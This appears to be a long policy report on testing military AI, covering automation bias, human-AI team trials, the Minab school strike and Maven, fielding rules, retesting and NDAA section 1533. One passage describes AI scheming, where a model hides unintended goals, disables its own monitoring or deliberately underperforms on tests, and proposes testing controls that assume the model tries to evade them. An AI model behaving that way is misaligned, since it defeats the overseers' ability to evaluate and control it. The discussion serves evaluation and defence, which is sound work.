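The red-team example assumed that officers would notice eight of the ten bad plans that got past the software gate. A real headquarters would have to measure that rate, because officers who trust the agent may barely read its plans. This tendency to accept a machine's output when it should be questioned is called automation bias. Richard and colleagues warn that an operator's presence does not guarantee human oversight. They did not assess oversight themselves, because that requires experiments on people, which were outside the test practices they reviewed.

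### How an accurate model can make a worse team

Suppose the drone's model classifies 10,000 vehicles as military or civilian and gets 5% of them wrong. An operator sees each answer and accepts or reverses it. The operator reverses a fifth of the model's errors, but also 3% of its correct answers.

| | Model right (9,500) | Model wrong (500) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator accepts | 9,215 correct | 400 errors |
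| Operator reverses | 285 errors | 100 correct |

The model alone makes 500 errors, and the team makes 685, or 6.9%. If e is the model's error rate, c the share of its errors that the operator catches, and w the share of its correct answers that the operator wrongly overrules, then

team error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

The operator reduces the total only if ce is greater than (1 − e)w. This condition becomes harder to meet as the model improves, because the operator has fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to spoil. The table shows the same operator with different models.

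| Model's error rate | Team's error rate | Share of errors the operator must catch to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.4% | 12% |
| 10% | 10.7% | 27% |
| 5% | 6.9% | 57% |
| 1% | 3.8% | Impossible |

The operator helps the weakest model but nearly quadruples the best model's errors. Real operators would probably overrule a better model less often, but they might also check it less carefully.

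An operator can be worth keeping even if the total number of errors rises. In the first example, the operator removes 100 errors and adds 285, which is worthwhile if each error removed matters at least 2.85 times as much as each one added. If the operator mostly stops buses from being labelled as tanks but causes some real tanks to be missed, many commanders would accept the extra errors. Testers should therefore report all four cells of the table, separately for military and civilian vehicles.

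### Evidence on automation bias

Experiments suggest that the problem is common. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses appeared in decision-making tasks. Working together improved results when people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better, as the arithmetic above would predict. The tasks were mostly civilian and the AI systems are now old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a brigade staff.

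In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied a task closer to a military decision. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from a human or an AI, and recorded whether people changed their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little more relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers. Still, the result is a reason to record how much experience with AI each operator in a trial has, since a short training course might turn distrust into over-trust.

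Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, expect language models to make automation bias worse, because the models write fluent recommendations with precise coordinates and ranked targets. They also describe the opposite failure, in which operators learn to distrust a model whose weaknesses nobody has mapped and then work around it. They offer no measurements of either failure in military use. Testers have to look for both, because a unit can reduce one by increasing the other.

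### The three-arm trial

A three-arm trial assigns comparable cases to people alone, the AI alone, and people working with the AI. In March 2026, US agencies requested a test harness meant to support this design. They wanted to know "whether human-AI teams achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone", according to the announcement as quoted by Defense News correspondent Peck.

The first two arms, which test the AI and the operators separately, cannot show how well they perform together. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably changed since then, but if those figures still held, analysts who accepted every answer from Maven would be right about 60% of the time. If Maven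 and the analysts made mistakes independently, and the analysts always kept whichever answer was correct, they would be right about 94% of the time. Only the third arm, which tests analysts and software together, shows where in that range, or below it, a real team falls.

Feffer's opinion column *Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Stupidity* reports a result more favorable to AI. In a US Air Force targeting exercise in January, AI worked over 100 times faster than people and produced tactically viable answers 97% of the time, against 48% for people. This second-hand account has the same gap, as it gives no figure for officers using the AI. Officers who write viable plans only about half the time might still be good at spotting bad AI plans, or they might make good ones worse.

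Finding people for a trial looks feasible. ExecutiveGov's *US, Allies Test AI-Enabled Human-Machine Teaming in Coalition Battle Management Sprint* describes DASH 3, an exercise in Las Vegas in which six industry teams and a military innovation team worked alongside coalition operators.

#### How many decisions

For the drone, testers can often measure the AI's performance alone without a separate test. If they log the model's answer before the operator responds, they have both the model's result and the team's result for the same vehicle. In the running example, about 880 such decisions give an 80% chance of detecting that the team does worse than the model. If the model and the team were tested on different vehicles, each would need about 2,550 decisions. This method doesn't work if the operator steers the drone, because the operator's choices then affect the model's input. The planning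 agent also needs separate AI-only runs, because an officer's questions change what it does next.

The calculation treats the decisions as independent, but 880 decisions by one sergeant reveal little about other sergeants. Suppose 20 operators make 44 decisions each, and 5% of the variation in results comes from differences between operators. The 880 decisions then provide only about as much information as 280 independent ones.

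Measuring how often operators catch errors is harder, because an accurate model makes few of them. A model that is wrong 5% of the time makes about 44 errors in 880 decisions. If operators catch nine of those, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. Testers can plant more errors, but an operator who sees the model fail every third time will become suspicious and probably check more carefully than in the field. It is better to keep errors rare and use more operators, although that makes the trial longer. Planted errors should also resemble the model's real ones, because obvious mistakes, such as a tank labelled as a cow, are too easy to catch.

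#### Realistic conditions

Tests in a quiet room overstate how well people perform, because they have time to check everything. DefenseScoop reports that the agencies wanted the harness to simulate operational stress and failing networks in a repeatable way. In such a test, a drone operator might have to answer radio calls while the video freezes for two seconds at a time. A planning officer might have to handle four other tasks late at night while the agent can't reach two of its databases.

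Testers should run every arm under both calm and difficult conditions, because the best arrangement may differ between them. With a good connection, the officer can check the agent's figure for a bridge's load limit against a second source. When the connection drops, the officer may have only the agent's figure, and people working from a paper map may do better.

#### Whether anyone built the harness

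Companies had until 24 March 2026 to respond. By early December, the Defense Innovation Unit did not appear to have announced a contract or a working version. Even with a finished harness, each programme would have to find typical military users and give them enough time to learn the system.

The need to test operators and AI together has since grown. According to Kane and Chaudhry, on 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of companies allowed to supply advanced models to its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate them. An officer who has learned where one company's model tends to fail may look for errors in the wrong places when another model replaces it, so a team's test results with one model may not hold for another.

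### What to measure

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that the Pentagon develop measures for teams of people and AI. The following six measures would cover the two running examples.

| Measure | Drone operator | Planning officer |
|---|---|---|
| Catching AI errors | Share of wrong labels rejected | Share of faulty plans stopped or repaired |
| Keeping correct answers | Share of right labels accepted | Share of sound plans that survive editing |
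| Decision time | Seconds from box to report | Minutes from request to signed plan, including checks |
| Workload | Radio calls missed while watching the video | Rated effort; other duties left undone |
| Understanding of limits | Success at predicting when the model will fail | Recognising requests outside the agent's envelope |
| Effect of approval | Reports that change because the operator must confirm them | Errors removed and added between draft and signature |

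An operator can recite the manual without understanding the model. Suppose the drone's model is right 95% of the time in daylight and 60% at dusk, and the operator accepts 90% of its labels in both. The operator may know that the model is less accurate at dusk but isn't acting on it. Testers can also show operators a scene, ask them to predict whether the model will label it correctly, and compare the predictions with the results.

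An approval step needs its own test because approval records can be read in more than one way. If an officer signs 98 of 100 plans, the agent may be very good or the officer may not be reading them. If testers slip in 20 plans that send tanks over bridges too weak to hold them and the officer signs 18, it is much more likely that the officer isn't reading. Testers can also run some plans through a sandbox without the approval step and compare the outcomes. If approval adds ten minutes and changes nothing, the staff needs to give the officer better information, more time or fewer plans. There may still be legal reasons to require a signature, but it should not then count in the assurance case as protection against errors.

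Richard and colleagues add that operators can match their trust to a system's performance only if that performance has a known baseline. If the agent's memory changes how it behaves, trust that was reasonable at first may be misplaced two months later. Testers therefore have to repeat a team trial when the agent's version or memory changes enough to affect performance.

### Maven and the Minab school strike

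On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, named 157 people who died. It counted 123 children, all aged 13 or younger.

The evidence that the United States was responsible is strong. Just Security reports that missile fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk, which no other country in the conflict is known to operate, and that a preliminary US military inquiry found American forces likely responsible. According to Airwars, as of June the US government had not officially admitted harming civilians but had said the attack "correlated" with US strikes on a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base. President Trump said that month that nothing had made him believe the United States did it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

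The military's use of Maven in the wider campaign is also well established. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* states that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior officials said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons. Accounts differ on the role of Anthropic's Claude, which the military used with Maven. Kane and Chaudhry write that the US command used Claude to generate and prioritise targets, while The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not create targets directly but helps find points of interest for intelligence officers. None of these reports establishes what any software did with the school's record.

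#### Reports of stale intelligence

In most accounts, the cause was old data. The inquiry's main finding was reportedly that an entry from the Defense Intelligence Agency was outdated. One person familiar with the strike told the Washington Post that the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target, according to a March story in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Another knew of an arms depot target in the same area but could not say whether the US had hit the school by mistake.

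Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who did not compare old and new images would have had little reason to doubt the entry. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN of repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officers reportedly ignored those warnings. An official quoted by KEYT said the failures went back years and involved several layers of the system.

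#### The dispute over AI

Officials told The New York Times that the strike probably resulted from human error and that new technology was an unlikely cause. Just Security reports that investigators were still considering human failure, an AI-assisted targeting system or both. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* relays a stronger claim, that Maven adopted the wrong classification and passed it on without verification. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

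Those who suspect over-reliance point mainly to the pace. In a report on MyJoyOnline, Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London argued that prioritising speed and scale leaves very little time to verify that targets are not civilian. Schwarz added that people who hand much of their critical thinking to software "just become reliant on the software".

Schwarz's argument is about AI in mission planning generally and is not evidence about this strike. GZERO Media cautions that AI gets blamed even when nobody has shown that the military used it. The officials who blame people rather than AI have an interest in protecting a system they rely on, so their account also needs supporting documents.

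#### What the Pentagon has not released

Investigators submitted their findings to the US command in April, according to KEYT. On 13 July, members of Congress called for the findings to be released (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In September, Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) cited officials involved in the investigation who said the US knew within hours that it was responsible. Press TV is Iranian state media, so its account needs confirmation. The Pentagon had not published the findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). The public therefore cannot see who last checked the school's entry, what Maven displayed, or how long anyone looked at it.

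### Tests that could have exposed the failure

If the press accounts of stale data are right, a test of the software alone might have found nothing wrong, because a program that reads "factory" in a database and displays "factory" is working correctly. Callahan's scenario of a target near a school would probably have missed the problem too, because it tests how a system weighs a school that is in its data.

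Analysts could run the simplest useful test without AI, by drawing 299 entries at random from the target list and comparing each with current imagery. If 1% of the list is wrong, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad entry. A 1% error rate would mean about ten wrong sites among 1,000 targets.

Checking a sample would show that the list was unreliable, but the sample might not include the school. Checking every entry would be feasible for targets chosen in advance. Assuming 20 minutes per entry, checking 1,000 entries would take 333 hours, or about four working days for ten analysts. Targets that appear during the fighting need a faster check.

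A team trial could then help show whether the software makes matters worse. Testers would plant outdated entries in a copy of the target database and make current images available to anyone who asked. Some staffs would work with Maven and others without it. If staffs without Maven approved 18 of 20 outdated entries and those with it approved 19, the main problem would be the data. If the figures were 8 without Maven and 19 with it, Maven or the pace it encouraged would be the more likely cause.

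Testers should vary the pace at which targets reach reviewers. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. At 20 minutes per check, keeping up would take 14 reviewers working at all times. The number of reviewers the US command had is not public, and it may have reviewed many of the targets before the war. A trial could find the rate at which reviewers stop asking for new images, and the command could set its limit below that rate.

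Adding reviewers won't help if they all read the same outdated entry. They will make the same mistakes and may catch almost none of the resulting errors, however careful they are. Testers should report one catch rate for errors visible on the operator's screen and another for errors that only a second source would reveal.

Finally, testers could attach a warning to an old entry and follow it through the system. They would record whether the warning reached the person approving the strike, whether that person could stop the strike, and whether the software allowed approval without a new check. If CNN's sources are right, this would have tested the step that failed.

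## Deciding to field a system and when to test it again

Someone has to decide whether the evidence from trials of the drone, the planning agent and their users is good enough to field the system. Richard and colleagues separate this decision from testing and evaluation. A fielding authority, usually outside the test organisation, weighs the testers' judgement alongside operational need, cost and schedule, and decides what level of performance is acceptable.

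### Accepting the remaining risk

Suppose the drone's model found 95% of tanks by day, 70% at dusk and almost none under one kind of netting. An official could refuse to field the drone, approve it, or approve it for daylight patrols only. An official who limits it to daylight still accepts that it will miss about one tank in twenty, and more wherever the enemy has the netting, and that it may have faults nobody found. The written decision should name the official and list the known failures, because the unit that receives the drone did not see the trials.

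Agencies should set pass marks before testing, since an official who badly wants a drone can find reasons to accept 90% instead of 95%. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) proposes that agencies write the results they expect into the test plan and compare the real results with them. It also suggests putting these expectations into prototype contracts, so that a company would win the production contract only by meeting them.

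Pistillo and Stix draw on the work of Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming. A model schemes when it pursues goals its users did not intend and hides this from them. Pistillo and Stix want agencies to check whether a language model will, for example, disable its own monitoring or deliberately do badly in a test. They know of no evaluation that can prove a model will behave as intended, so they compare theirs to a background check, which can only turn up reasons for doubt.

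Testers would also test the controls around the model, assuming that the model is trying to evade them. They could order the planning agent to write to the logistics database by any means available, then check whether the software gate stops it. The official deciding whether to field the system can use that result without guessing what the model intends.

### Widening use in stages

Approval can also come in steps. Pistillo and Stix want operational testing to start with low-stakes work, few permissions and unclassified information, and to move gradually to more serious work. A system that behaves worryingly at any point would go back to developmental testing.

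| Stage | What the agent does | Tasks in a row without a serious failure | Failure rate ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Drafts plans that nobody uses | 59 | 5% or more |
| One staff | Offers options on real tasks, with read-only access | 299 | 1% or more |
| Several staffs | Does the same for many brigades at once | 2,995 | 0.1% or more |

A clean record in one stage is a reason to move to the next, but it does not show how the agent will perform there. In shadow use, for example, no officer argues with the agent or changes the request halfway through. The record also starts again when the model changes.

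### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon has a specific rule, Directive 3000.09, on who decides whether to field autonomous weapons. It dates from 2012 and was last revised in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The current text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, including armed platforms that people operate remotely.

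The directive requires realistic developmental and operational testing, including against adversaries who adapt. After a change to the system, testers must check that its safety features still work. Most weapons that choose and attack targets on their own also need senior review, once before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. Some defensive systems under human supervision are exempt, and the Deputy Secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart of these decisions and a working group to help programmes through them, but no major new limits.

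Whether the systems in the running examples need senior review depends on definitions. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The drone's operator makes the decisions, so the drone would not need senior review even if it were armed. The planning agent is not a weapon on the usual reading.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that this reading is out of date, because software that assigns targets and directs drones can make the lethal decision. Its proposed definition would cover such software if it could select and engage targets without an operator. That definition would not cover the planning agent as long as an officer approves each plan. But the paper also says the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which could include the planning agent. Whoever revises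 the directive would have to choose between these two scopes. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 version seems to remain in force.

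### The case for speed

Senior review and long trials take time, and the Pentagon's leaders argue that delay is now the greater danger. The AI strategy that Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026 describes military AI as a race and states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). It argues that commercial models are improving so quickly that a force can't work with models "months or years old". The strategy tells the chief AI office to arrange for new models to be ready for use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models.

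The strategy also favours learning about a system by using it in the field. Units would try new software and report back within days, and developers would release updates faster than an enemy could adapt. Continued funding for a tool would depend on data about its usage and its effects on the mission. Usage alone would be a weak measure, because troops sometimes use tools they distrust when they have nothing better.

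The strategy lists test and evaluation among its "blockers", along with contracting, hiring and security approvals. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as operational risks. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. It therefore can't cancel the operational tests that Congress requires for major programmes, but it could waive steps that exist only in Pentagon policy. Under the strategy's wording, those could include parts of Directive 3000.09. The board should at least record each waiver in the system's assurance case, so that the fielding official knows which evidence is missing.

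#### When speed wins

A hypothetical example shows when the argument for speed holds. Suppose a headquarters uses an agent to produce 50 plans a day, and 10% of them are faulty. A new model would cut this to 6%, but it has a one-in-five chance of a hidden fault that would make 36% of its plans faulty. Testers could find the fault in 30 days.

If the new model is sound, the headquarters will produce 60 extra faulty plans by waiting for the test. The chance that it is sound is 80%, so waiting adds an expected 48 faulty plans. If the model has the fault, fielding it at once adds 13 faulty plans a day until the staff notice and return to the old model. The chance of a fault is 20%, so fielding at once adds an expected 2.6 faulty plans for each day the fault would go unnoticed. Fielding at once is better only if the staff would notice the fault within about 18 days.

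The case for speed is therefore strongest where faults are easy to see and undo. If officers carefully check ten plans a day, they would probably notice a jump to 36% within a day or two. They might never notice a hidden fault, such as reliance on outdated intelligence. The calculation also counts every faulty plan equally, although one that sends a column over a weak bridge could outweigh all the others.

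#### The June memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also calls for the rapid adoption of AI, directing agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay" and remove unnecessary barriers to deployment. But it makes assurance one of its four pillars and requires rigorous testing. It gave the Director of National Intelligence and the Pentagon, acting through the head of the National Security Agency, 120 days to submit standard test methods.

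One provision requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would help with retesting, because a headquarters won't know to retest its planning agent if nobody tells it about an update.

### Whether testing capacity kept up

Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the barriers were overdue for removal, but in August 2026 they argued that the Pentagon had removed them without building the staff, policies and infrastructure that broad adoption needs. They note that the strategy set the 30-day requirement but deferred guidance on how to meet it. They also say that the department missed its July deadline for initial demonstrations of its priority AI projects and has not reported on their status. The Pentagon had announced one of those projects, Agent Network,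 in June, but the announcement does not count as a demonstration.

A 2025 benchmark shows why evaluation matters. Leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of its short factual questions, depending on the task and model. Those rates may not apply to current models, but the wide range supports the view that a model's reliability on one task is a poor guide to its reliability on another.

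Kane and Chaudhry's criticism of the memorandum needs two corrections. They write that it mandates deploying new models in a month, but the 30-day target comes from the January strategy and does not appear in the memorandum's published text. They also write that the memorandum does not identify an office responsible for assurance. It names the officials who must write test methods and a strategy for managing AI risks, but not who will run the tests on each system. They are right that it directs no new money to the work.

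The Pentagon does not appear to have replied to the article, but the January strategy answers it indirectly by accepting imperfect models for the sake of speed. How well that works depends on the department's ability to notice a bad model and withdraw it, which also takes trained people and test equipment.

#### Fewer independent testers

The Pentagon had already cut the staff of its operational test office before the strategy, in a May 2025 order that cited efficiency. According to the order, an internal review had found redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops.

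The effects of the cuts are only partly known. The office was watching about one in seven fast-track programmes in February 2026, but without a comparable figure from before the cuts, nobody can say how much they contributed to this low coverage. DOT&E reported for fiscal year 2025 that it planned to study the effect of "recent T&E workforce reductions" and identify missing expertise in priority areas and emerging technology. No public evidence links the cuts to an AI system that failed in the field, but such evidence would be harder to find with fewer testers and no public reports.

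#### The alternative pathway

Congress also created an "alternative test and evaluation pathway for new warfighting capabilities" in the defence act for fiscal year 2026, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Fostering Innovation & Technology*. The committee's summary also lists a digital test environment and a pilot programme to use commercial software innovations in testing. It does not specify which programmes qualify for the pathway or which tests they may skip.

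The pathway could suit AI well if it replaced one long trial with staged fielding and frequent retests. If it only shortened the trial, officials would decide with less evidence. We could tell which it does from its terms on who judges the results, what a programme must measure in service, and who can halt the programme.

### What fits into 30 days

Supporting a claim of 99% reliability at 95% confidence takes 299 live trials without a failure. At ten trials a day, these would fill a 30-day test period and leave no time to install the model, get security approval, check the recordings or fix anything. If those tasks take ten days, testers can run only 200 trials.

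| Days left for live trials | Trials | Reliability that a clean record supports |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 94.2% |
| 10 | 100 | 97.0% |
| 20 | 200 | 98.5% |
| 30 | 300 | 99.0% |
| 300 | 3,000 | 99.9% |

A single failure breaks the plan. Testers who allow for one need 473 trials, or 48 days.

The amount of testing also grows with the number of suppliers. If each of the eight companies cleared for the Pentagon's most highly classified networks releases a new model every three months, testers will have 32 models a year to test. Giving each model 299 trials would take one site about 957 days at ten trials a day, so finishing within the year would require three sites testing nearly every day.

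Frequent replacement also limits what anyone can know about the version in use. If a headquarters changes models every 30 days and officers fully check ten of its tasks a day, they will check only about 300 tasks before each version is replaced. To support a claim of 99.9% reliability in that time, someone would have to judge 100 independent tasks a day.

The strategy does not require this, however. Its target is for new models to be available within 30 days, and a headquarters can keep using the old one. The new model could run in shadow during that month, receiving the same requests while officers act only on the old agent's plans. That would meet the target in a limited sense and produce evidence of how the new model handles real work, but the headquarters would have to run two models and judge both sets of plans.

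### Testing only what changed

After an update, testers can save a lot of time by working out which evidence still holds. For the drone, results for the airframe, camera and radio link still hold if the new recognition model runs on the same processor at the same speed. Testers can also reuse the recorded video, and run the new model on it in hours, if the earlier flights followed fixed paths that did not depend on the model's labels.

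Suppose testers replay 3,000 recorded encounters through both the old and new models. The new model finds 70 tanks that the old one missed, and misses 40 that the old one found. Its recall rises by one percentage point, which looks like an improvement overall. But if 30 of the 40 newly missed tanks appeared at dusk, a unit that patrols at dusk may be getting a worse drone. Testers could approve the new model for daylight, keep the old one for dusk, and spend their live trials on dusk encounters. They should also keep some footage sealed for a final check.

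Less of the test evidence for the planning agent still applies after its language model is replaced, because each step of its work may change. Earlier checks on the software gate and the sandbox's isolation still apply if neither has changed. Software can rerun hundreds of staff problems overnight, along with every attack that worked before. Officers then need to read a sample of the transcripts and any run in which the new agent reached its answer in an unfamiliar way.

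Richard and colleagues describe two ways to settle such questions in advance. Screening rules set out which evidence remains valid after each kind of change. A change control plan, an idea from medical device regulation, covers a limited range of future changes that are approved before anyone makes them. The drone's plan might let developers retrain the model on new images of the same vehicles, provided that recall on sealed images falls by no more than two points in any light condition. A new camera would be outside the plan and need fresh approval.

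### When to test again

Some changes are announced, and each of these should trigger a stated set of tests. The system should run with a temporary limit until the tests are complete.

| Trigger | Example | New evidence needed | Until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | A supplier replaces the agent's language model | Replayed tasks, old attacks, a short trial with officers | Keep the old model in use |
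| New tool | The agent gains a route planner | Tasks that use it, permission checks, attacks through it | Switch the tool off |
| New data source | An ally's scouts send reports | Accuracy checks, planted errors and hostile instructions | Block the source |
| New mission | The drone moves from farmland to towns | Live encounters and false alarms in towns | Treat towns as outside the envelope |
| New enemy tactic | Crews weld cages onto tanks | Repeated encounters with caged tanks | Warn units and use other sensors |

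An enemy won't announce a new tactic, so units need a quick way to report that the drone missed something. The agent can also change without notice. Richard and colleagues give the example of a system that keeps the operational picture up to date from one watch to the next. It passes on its own inferences along with observations, without marking which is which. Its behaviour changes as these build up, but its version number stays the same, so nothing in current practice prompts a retest. Freezing its memory would keep the system as it was when tested, but would also remove the continuity that made it useful.

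#### Monitoring in service

Richard and colleagues find that monitoring is more mature for a system's data than for an agent's behaviour. They suggest, as one remedy, keeping a frozen copy of the agent with the model, settings and starting memory that passed the test. Staff periodically give the copy a sample of live requests and compare its answers with the working agent's. To interpret the differences, they need to know how much the agent normally varies from run to run. The frozen copy avoids a weakness of monitors that keep updating their baseline for normal behaviour, which are good at catching sudden changes but can absorb a slow decline into the baseline.

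Small changes take time to detect. If the share of faulty plans rises from 6% to 12%, staff would need to check about 120 plans to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, which takes 12 days at ten plans a day. Nobody has established how much change should lead to a retest, a rollback or retirement, and Richard and colleagues list this as a main unresolved problem. Until someone does, each programme has to set its own thresholds, preferably before fielding.

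#### Rolling back

A rollback returns the system to an earlier version. This is fairly simple for the drone if the old model is still installed and still suits the camera. The planning agent is harder to roll back because its memory may contain conclusions that the faulty model wrote. Restoring a copy of the memory from before the update removes those conclusions, along with every true fact the agent has learned since. Other agents may also hold copies of the errors. If each item in memory records its source, staff can trace and correct whatever depended on a bad conclusion, though Richard and colleagues note that few deployed systems seem to keep such records.

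Units should rehearse rolling back to the previous model and time how long it takes. The contract also has to guarantee access to that model, because the headquarters can't roll back if the supplier has withdrawn it.

#### Owners and expiry dates

Evidence can go out of date even if no trigger occurs and no monitor raises an alarm. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend expiry conditions for evidence and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty. The register for the two running examples might look like this.

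| Evidence | Owner | Expires |
|---|---|---|
| 299 daylight encounters | Drone programme's test lead | With a new model or camera, or after 12 months |
| Attacks using covers and netting | Red-team lead | When units report a new covering, or after six months |
| Trial with drone operators | Unit's training officer | With a new display or model, or when half the operators have left |
| Agent's normal variation | Headquarters system manager | With a new model or tool, or after 30 days |

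The Federation of American Scientists says there is no consensus on how often to benchmark a deployed model, and recommends that the Pentagon study the question. It proposes continuous benchmarking that would start before a contract is awarded, with companies required to take part, and continue after deployment. The chief AI office would keep the benchmarks and results in a central repository so officials could compare a model's performance across versions. The proposal would add $10 million to a $10 million budget for testing and research.

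Such a repository would make many retests easier, because a programme could rerun a stored benchmark instead of designing a new one. The operator trial and the live encounters would still need people and a range. Officials also need to decide in advance what happens when evidence expires without being replaced. A reminder is easy to ignore during a war. A stronger rule would automatically narrow the mission envelope to what the remaining evidence supports and require the fielding official to sign any extension. If the drone's dusk trials expired, for example, it would return to daylight patrols until someone repeated the trials or that official accepted the risk in writing.

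## Who could require common tests within a country

Pass marks, expiry dates and retesting rules bind only the programmes that adopt them. To make every service use the same ones, someone must be able to withhold something, such as money, permission to field a system or a connection to a military network, from programmes that refuse. In the United States, many of the officials with those powers are also under pressure to deploy AI quickly.

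### Five American candidates

Four Pentagon offices and NIST, the civilian standards institute, could each play a part.

| Body | Power over programmes | Access to secrets | Independence | Skill and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational test office | Approves operational test plans for major programmes, but can't veto fielding | Yes | Strong | Long experience of testing; shrinking staff and budget |
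| Developmental testing office | Sets policy; its guidebooks are optional | Yes | Moderate | Wrote the Pentagon's AI test guidebooks |
| Test Resource Management Center | Oversees spending on the main ranges | Yes | Moderate | Ranges and instruments; less AI expertise |
| Chief AI office | Heads the Pentagon team that must write a common framework | Yes | Weak, because it fields AI itself | Shared test tools; too few staff for responsible AI |
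| NIST | None over the Pentagon | Its sealed testbed excludes classified data | Strong | Expert in measurement; little knowledge of combat |

The operational test office is the natural judge. A major weapon programme generally can't enter full production until operational testing is complete, and the office reports the results to both Congress and the Secretary of Defense. The Secretary can still field a weapon that gets a bad report. Most AI also lies outside the office's regular coverage, and the office's budget may shrink further. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. If its spending on fast-track programmes fell in proportion, and it had to watch all 110 of them instead of 15, it would have about one twenty-second as much to spend on each.

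The other three Pentagon candidates all report to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who is in charge of developmental test policy, the Test Resource Management Center and, since August 2025, the chief AI office. The Under Secretary could combine the guidebooks, the ranges and the shared test software into one requirement without negotiating with another part of the department. But testing would be less independent, because the chief AI office leads Agent Network and is responsible for making new models available within 30 days, so it would be evaluating its own work. It should supply the tools, but someone else should decide whether the results are good enough.

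NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests commercial models, mostly under voluntary agreements with the companies that make them. NIST would not need classified images to define how to count the tanks a drone finds, but it could not judge how many missed tanks a brigade can tolerate.

The Secretary of Defense could largely standardise testing by ordering every service to use one framework, since Pentagon policy, unlike guidance, binds programmes. But such an order would be easier to drop than a requirement in statute, because the next Secretary could cancel it and the department's Barrier Removal Board could waive it in the meantime.

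### Section 1533

Congress came closest to requiring common AI tests in section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. The text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), requires the Secretary to set up a cross-functional team led by the chief AI officer. Its members come from the services, the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the offices responsible for information technology, research and buying weapons. The research chief represents developmental testing. The operational test office has no guaranteed seat, but the Secretary may add one.

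The team must write a standard framework for assessing AI models. It must include performance standards, test procedures, security requirements, and rules for documenting how developers built a model. The framework must also cover compliance with ethical principles and state how long a validation lasts.

One provision would let the Pentagon meet the framework's requirements with assessments by other federal agencies, so a NIST score could count. The statute does not require the Army to accept a Navy result. Between parts of the Pentagon, it requires only "mechanisms for collaboration".

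| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the team |
| 1 January 2027 | Name "functional leads", the organisations responsible for AI in each field |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Assess every major AI system |
| 31 December 2030 | Close the team and pass its duties to a successor |

The Secretary must consider whether each functional lead can set assessment standards. This suggests a common form with different measures for each field. That makes sense because a score that suits the drone's recognition model would be useless for a payroll assistant. But the drone and the planning agent could fall under different leads who define failure differently.

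In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) criticise the section for leaving important terms such as "governance structures" undefined and for setting long deadlines. A supplier that releases a new model every three months will release about eight between the act's passage and the deadline for assessing major systems. They accept that Congress had a reason to leave out performance thresholds, since numbers in a statute go out of date and are hard to change. A more serious omission is that the section attaches no consequence to a bad assessment, so a headquarters could fail every test in the framework and keep using its agent.

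#### Which systems count as major

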